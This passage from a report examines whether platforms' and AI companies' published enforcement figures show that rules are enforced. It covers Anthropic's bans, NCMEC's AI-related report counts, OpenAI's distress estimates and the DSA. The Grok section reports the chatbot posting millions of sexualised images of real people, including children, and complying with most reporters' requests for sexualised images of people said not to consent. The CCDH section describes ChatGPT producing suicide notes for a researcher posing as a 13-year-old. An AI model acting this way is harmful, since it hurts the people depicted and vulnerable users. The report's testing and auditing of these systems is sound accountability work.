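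When removal took less than nine hours on average, it eliminated 95–100% of the illegal content in circulation and of people's exposure to it. With a one-day delay, views fell by only about 60%. With delays beyond about 46 days, feeds contained practically as much illegal content as if the platform had removed nothing. The estimated delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all exceed 46 days.

The general result is convincing because it agrees with the Capitol study, which used real engagement. The figures for individual platforms are much less reliable. Platforms cite their own terms instead of the law in more than 99% of statements, so the audit covers a small and unusual group of removals. Copyright accounts for 92% of the YouTube statements, and a rights holder may not notice a copied video for years. For hate speech, the estimated delays were 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, so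 the 286-day figure is a poor guide to how YouTube handles hate speech.

The exposure estimates have other limitations. Simulated users see only posts shared by accounts they follow, whereas TikTok and YouTube also recommend many posts from accounts users don't follow. The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. Because the database covers only posts that platforms acted on, the real delays could be longer than estimated.

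The researchers also needed to know how common illegal posts are, so they used data from the Future of Free Speech project, which had followed comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Between 0.5% and 11.5% of the comments disappeared, depending on the country and platform, and at least 87% of those that disappeared were legal. These legal comments were not necessarily removed by mistake, because a legal comment can break a platform's rules, and some commenters and page owners delete comments themselves. Truong and colleagues call their estimate of illegal content an upper bound, but it omits illegal comments that stayed up and so could be too low. The simulation gave similar results across a wide range of values for this estimate.

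Platforms can reply that they act quickly once they know about a post. Their DSA reports for 2024 give median response times of under 24 hours. Truong and colleagues accept that much of the delay probably occurs before anyone detects or reports the content. They recommend that platforms add the time of detection or notice to each statement, which would show whether detection or review was slow. They also warn that strict deadlines could push companies to delete legal posts.

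Fast removal after a notice can still be worthwhile. University of Technology Sydney's *Government regulation may curb social media harmful content* describes a 2023 study by Schneider and Rizoiu, which found that government-required moderation can reduce harm when the turnaround is short. Even late removal helps some victims, since an intimate image can resurface years after most people saw it.

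### Test accounts and advertising review

Test accounts measure what a particular kind of user sees. New Mexico's investigators used accounts posing as children before the state sued Meta, and Ofcom now runs test accounts too. On the invented platform, a tester might register as a 13-year-old, follow popular accounts and record the next 2,000 posts. If 10 of those posts broke a rule, the rate would be 0.5%, ten times the company's published prevalence. One account's feed may be unusual, so the tester would need many accounts with different ages and interests to find out whether teenagers consistently see more violations.

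Advertising is easier to test because platforms keep public archives of the adverts they run. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) used Facebook's archive to test enforcement of the rule that advertisers must declare political adverts. When an advertiser failed to do so, Facebook was supposed to detect the advert itself. The researchers searched 33.8 million adverts from about 215,000 advertisers for undeclared political adverts that Facebook had missed and non-political adverts that it had wrongly treated as political.

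Facebook missed 161 undeclared political adverts for every 100 adverts it detected, so it caught at most 38% of them (100 of 261). The true share was lower because some of the adverts it detected weren't political, including 55% of those detected in the United States.

This audit estimated both missed violations and wrongful detections from the same material, which the platforms' published figures rarely do. Its results are several years old and concern only one disclosure rule, so they don't show how well Meta now detects scams or hate speech in adverts. The same method could work for other rules if the archive kept the adverts that Meta rejected or removed.

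### Forms that discourage reports

Companies can also influence how many official reports of violations they receive. Under the DSA, someone who reports a post as illegal has a right to a prompt decision and information about how to challenge it. Reports that a post breaks the platform's own rules don't carry the same obligations. Platforms offer both routes, but the legal one is usually harder to find and takes longer. HateAid counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook as a breach of the rules, and at least 15 to report it as illegal. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* calls such obstacles "sludge", meaning unnecessary steps that make people give up.

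Das NETTZ's *Between Click and Consequence* (2025) asked 2,040 social media users in Germany to report content that courts had found criminal, using simulated versions of the reporting forms of Meta, TikTok and X. Only 11% of those using X's form chose to report it as illegal, compared with 9% on Meta's and 2% on TikTok's. People abandoned 27% of the legal reports but only 4% of the reports under platform rules.

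If 1,000 people tried to report illegal threats on the invented platform and behaved like those using Meta's form, about 90 would choose the legal route and 66 would finish. The company would then publish a figure of 66 legal notices for 1,000 attempts to report illegal content.

The form may not explain the whole difference between 27% and 4%, because people chose their own route, and those who picked the legal one may have been less sure what to do. On the other hand, the simulation left out the personal details that real forms often require, so real forms may deter more people. The DSA requires an explanation of why the content is illegal and a statement of good faith, which justifies a longer form but hardly ten extra clicks.

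The extra effort also does not necessarily produce a better response. Das NETTZ cites a test by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita, who reported 58 fraudulent Facebook posts through the legal route. A week later, 93% were still online. Meta removed 17% of the posts that Maldita reported under Meta's ordinary rules. If each group had 58 posts, Meta removed about four through the legal route and ten under its ordinary rules. That difference could be chance, but both removal rates are low.

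Meta has now agreed to simplify its forms for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that Meta's promises were legally binding and that the company had four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times, users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will be able to choose a common category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will fill in some details for them. It will also drop wording that suggests consulting a lawyer before filing a report.

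If the new forms work, Meta's count of legal notices should rise sharply in 2027 and its proactive rate may fall, but neither would mean that enforcement had got worse. HateAid or another tester could check enforcement by reporting the same kinds of post before and after the forms change and comparing how many Meta removes.

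## Do AI companies' usage reports show that their rules are enforced?

HateAid could report threats on Facebook because it could see them, but when someone asks a chatbot for help with a scam, usually only that person and the company can see the request. Outsiders therefore learn about misuse of AI services mainly from what the companies publish, such as the number of accounts they ban, the child abuse reports they file and descriptions of selected cases.

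### How AI services differ from social networks

Other people usually see a post on a social network, and one of them may report it. A person who asks a chatbot to write phishing emails has no reason to report the conversation. If an AI company published a proactive rate for this kind of misuse, it would therefore be close to 100% even if the company caught almost nobody.

Measuring prevalence as a share of views doesn't work well for chatbots either. A private conversation has one viewer, but it could help a criminal steal from thousands of people. The harm also tends to happen outside the conversation. An email provider that carries phishing messages may not know that a chatbot wrote them, and the AI company may never learn that anyone sent them.

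AI companies can also enforce a rule by training the model to refuse requests that break it. The number of banned users leaves out these refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model refused to help a banned user or helped them for weeks before the ban.

Some developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can forbid certain uses in the licence, but it has no conversations to monitor and no accounts to ban.

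### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
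| Second half of 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| First half of 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| First half of 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. The company could have had more users, caught a larger share of violators, or dealt with someone who opened accounts in bulk.

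The description of the bans has also changed. In February 2025 and again that August, Anthropic (2025) described them as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total may now include people who use Claude for homework in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, as well as people who use it to write malware. The description didn't change again before the jump to 11.4 million, so the new wording can't explain that increase by itself.

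The appeals suggest that Anthropic made many more mistakes in 2026. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold, while total bans rose eightfold. If Anthropic was right to restore those accounts, it had wrongly banned at least 42,000. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably lower, because a spammer with 1,000 banned accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban.

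OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts, but it does give the number of child abuse reports OpenAI sent to NCMEC, the American clearing house for them. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. These figures don't show how many offenders or separate images were involved, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image and also counts follow-up reports.

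Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the same half-year. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. Those categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. The figures are also hard to compare with earlier periods, because Anthropic previously counted pieces of content instead of reports.

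OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but the two services differ in how many people use them and in what those people can upload or create. Companies have to report only the material they know about, so a company that searches less thoroughly will report less. The difference in totals therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous or that OpenAI is more vigilant.

### From bans to a detection rate

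Suppose the invented company launches a chatbot and bans 10,000 accounts in six months, 9,000 of them correctly. Its detection rate depends on how many accounts broke the rules in total.

| Accounts that broke the rules | Rightly banned | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 9,000 | 75% |
| 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 900,000 | 9,000 | 1% |

As with takedown counts, the company would publish the same 10,000 in every row. Even the middle column doesn't count people. If a spammer opens a new account after each ban, the company can ban the same person 50 times. An attacker may also use someone else's account.

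The company could estimate the missing number by checking a random sample of conversations, although it would need strong privacy protection and, if violations were rare, would have to label many conversations. It could also have testers break the rules without warning the monitoring team. If the testers held 200 forbidden conversations and the team caught 60, the detection rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That rate would apply only to violators who behave like the testers, and real criminals may hide better.

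Outside tips provide a rougher check. If security firms independently identified 50 abusive accounts and the company had already banned 20 of them, it would have caught 40% of that group. That figure would underestimate the company's overall detection rate if the firms mainly noticed accounts the company had missed.

### Chosen cases

AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe operations they found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases of espionage, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

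In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to find targets, run phishing campaigns and rewrite malware whenever security software detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

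These accounts are much better evidence that Anthropic investigates serious misuse than a ban total is. They include methods and technical details that can help other companies look for the same attackers. They also show that enforcement sometimes came late, since the Russian group had already stolen the records. A threat report could therefore describe a case in which the investigators succeeded but the safeguards failed.

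Selected cases can't provide a detection rate. If Anthropic described 20 operations, there might have been five others or 5,000. For the same reason, readers can't infer much from how rarely Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, appear in the report. The company credits Mythos-class safeguards with greatly reducing harmful cyber use. That may be right, but undetected operations would also be missing from the report.

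### Amazon's million reports to NCMEC

The largest published figure on AI and child abuse had little to do with the misuse of AI. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Its headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction a day later saying that the total also included attempts to create such images.

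Most of the reports were still about something else. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed the following January that Amazon had filed 380,000 of them after scanning material it had collected to train its AI models. The scans compared files from the public web with a database of known abuse images. None of Amazon's reports concerned images that its models had made.

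The confusion began with NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explains that companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for text prompts that asked for them, for real abuse images that users uploaded to a chatbot, and for matches in training data. Pfefferkorn blamed Amazon for supplying too little detail and NCMEC for publicising a total without explaining it. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form but that companies decide what to put in it.

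In its defence, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the information needed to act on them, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned only in January 2026 that many of the matches were probably false. NCMEC criticised Amazon publicly even though, as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes, the company helps to fund it and has a seat on its board.

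NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks them down roughly as follows.

| What the reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to make it with uploaded images and text prompts | 30,000 |
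| Users who altered abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Unclear use of AI | 133,000 |

The rounded figures fall about 70,000 short of the total. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the third, fourth and fifth rows into 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. These reports make up about an eighth of the headline figure.

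Amazon then had people review its matches. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) disclosed that only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports were confirmed as abuse material, so the scan had a precision of 0.4%. The rest were false positives, and the company withdrew them.

Such scans convert each image into a short code, and similar images get similar codes. The company decides how similar two codes must be to count as a match. Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. It said it scanned billions of items. At that scale, even a tiny error rate can produce far more false matches than real ones. If Amazon scanned 2 billion items, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800.

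A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, because wrongly deleting a million harmless images from billions does little harm, but it is bad for reports to an organisation that has to look for children in danger. Amazon says it has since improved its scans and will include more information in its reports. NCMEC confirmed that Amazon's reports became significantly more useful in early 2026.

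Comparing Pinterest's figures with NCMEC's records showed that Pinterest's figures were inconsistent. The same check would have found no problem with Amazon's figures, because Amazon and NCMEC both counted about 1.1 million reports, even though nearly all of those reports were wrong.

Even after the correction, AI-related reports increased. Excluding Amazon's, NCMEC received about 105,000 in the first half of 2025. If the 2024 total included all 30,759 of Amazon's AI reports from that year, other companies filed about 36,000 in all of 2024. OpenAI accounted for most of the new reports. Misuse may have grown, but OpenAI may also have had more uploads to scan.

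NCMEC also lists companies whose reports mostly contained too little information to show where the offence happened. In 2025 the list included Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Elon Musk's xAI. A company can therefore file many reports that are of little use to the police, even when the matches are correct.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published one set of figures that resembles prevalence. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of users who showed signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The third column below multiplies these percentages by the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had at the time.

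| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI worked with clinicians to write guides describing each kind of conversation, then used them to measure real conversations. It reported both a share of users and a share of messages, which avoided a weakness in Meta's prevalence reports. But the two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

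OpenAI warned that small changes in method could alter the estimates considerably because such conversations are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about a third of the users counted under suicidal planning would have been counted by mistake. The company called the figures initial estimates and gave no margin of error.

Steven Adler, who formerly led product safety work at OpenAI, criticised the release in The New York Times because it gave no earlier figures, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking. He called for regular reports like those of social media companies. OpenAI responded to the more alarming readings by saying that mental distress exists in every society, so some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will inevitably experience it. The estimates can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress.

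These figures also don't measure rule-breaking, because a suicidal user has done nothing wrong. The relevant rules are those OpenAI sets for its model. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that an updated model gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so any such score depends partly on who is judging. Because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would not show how many received a bad answer.

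### Counting Grok's images

In the Grok scandal, outsiders could measure an AI service's output because much of it was public. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results as public replies.

AI Forensics, a European research group, estimated the scale from about 20,000 images. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each estimated a total for the millions of images Grok had posted.

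| Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images with people showed them in minimal clothing |
| The New York Times | Nine days | 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 3 million sexualised images, 65% of 4.6 million |

CCDH's total is higher partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images, so chance error in the 65% is less than one percentage point. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 19,000–28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

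CCDH didn't examine the users' requests or the original photographs. Some of the people may have consented, and some of the originals may already have been sexualised. The 3 million figure is not a count of victims or of illegal images, but it is still strong evidence that Grok was producing this material on a very large scale.

Musk wrote in mid-January that he was "not aware" of any naked underage images made by Grok, and put the number at "literally zero." That doesn't directly contradict CCDH, which also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. But the public was asking a much broader question, and what Musk was aware of depended on how hard xAI had looked. X also announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

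Reuters then tested Grok's separate chatbot, where the results are private. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. In the first round, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). The reporters chose the requests, so this rate isn't an estimate for all users. But a drop in public images would not have proved that xAI had solved the problem, because the private chatbot was still producing sexualised images.

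### ChatGPT under the DSA

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties for very large services (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*) and could be fined if it doesn't (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

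The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider this unsettled. The law also requires a company to assess "related systems", and the chat function might qualify as one. If it doesn't, the strictest duties will not cover the conversations where most misuse takes place.

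The search engine label may also leave outsiders unable to check OpenAI's reports against individual records, because search engines, unlike online platforms, don't have to send statements of reasons to the Transparency Database.

OpenAI already publishes yearly reports under the DSA's basic rules. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the Sora video generator, user-made chatbots and a developer forum. It also explains that OpenAI records a warning as a suspension of service and, when it takes several actions over one item, counts each separately. Many of the reported "suspensions" could therefore involve users who never lost access.

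OpenAI had to describe the accuracy of its automated moderation in its report for 2024. It said a new version of its moderation software scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises how much precision a classifier keeps as it catches more violations. Readers cannot work out from the 42% figure how often either version was wrong.

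Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Anthropic says the Commission's template doesn't always suit such a service, which is a fair complaint because the template is designed for companies that moderate content users share with each other.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page explains how users can report illegal content, and CCDH tested the company's reporting form in September 2025. CCDH's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce material such as suicide notes and a very low-calorie diet plan, and reported the 20 worst answers. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* states that OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks, without identifying which report it was answering.

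The test used 20 reports from one account, so the true response rate could be as high as about 25%, which would still be poor. Some of the reported answers may have been harmful but legal, in which case the DSA may not have required a reply. OpenAI could also have corrected the model without telling the user. The test still exposes a gap in the usual figures, because the user was complaining about the chatbot and there was no offending account to ban.

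### Other reporting duties

Laws written for AI mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires a company to publish how many users broke its rules or what share of them it caught.

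Another 2025 California law does require a usage figure. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Like a takedown count, that number will leave out cases the software missed.

### What companies still don't publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The topics companies disclosed least about included how people use their models after release and the effects of that use. The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't prove that a company enforces its rules.

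Some of the same researchers had proposed a remedy in 2024. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, urged AI developers to publish regular reports before scandals forced them to, as scandals had forced social media companies. It recommended that someone other than the developer decide what the reports must contain, and that companies explain how they calculated each figure. Under those rules, Anthropic would have to separate bans for dangerous use from bans for living in an unsupported country, and OpenAI couldn't combine warnings with suspensions.

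Outside checks of usage enforcement are at an early stage. Neither Anthropic's Transparency Hub nor OpenAI's equivalent page mentions an independent audit of its figures. Anthropic gave outside auditors "employee-like access" in October 2026, according to a ZDNET headline listed in *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams*, an episode of the online speech podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech. Auditors with such access could in principle recheck a sample of bans and test the monitoring with planted cases. ChatGPT's first DSA audit will be compulsory but may cover only the search function.
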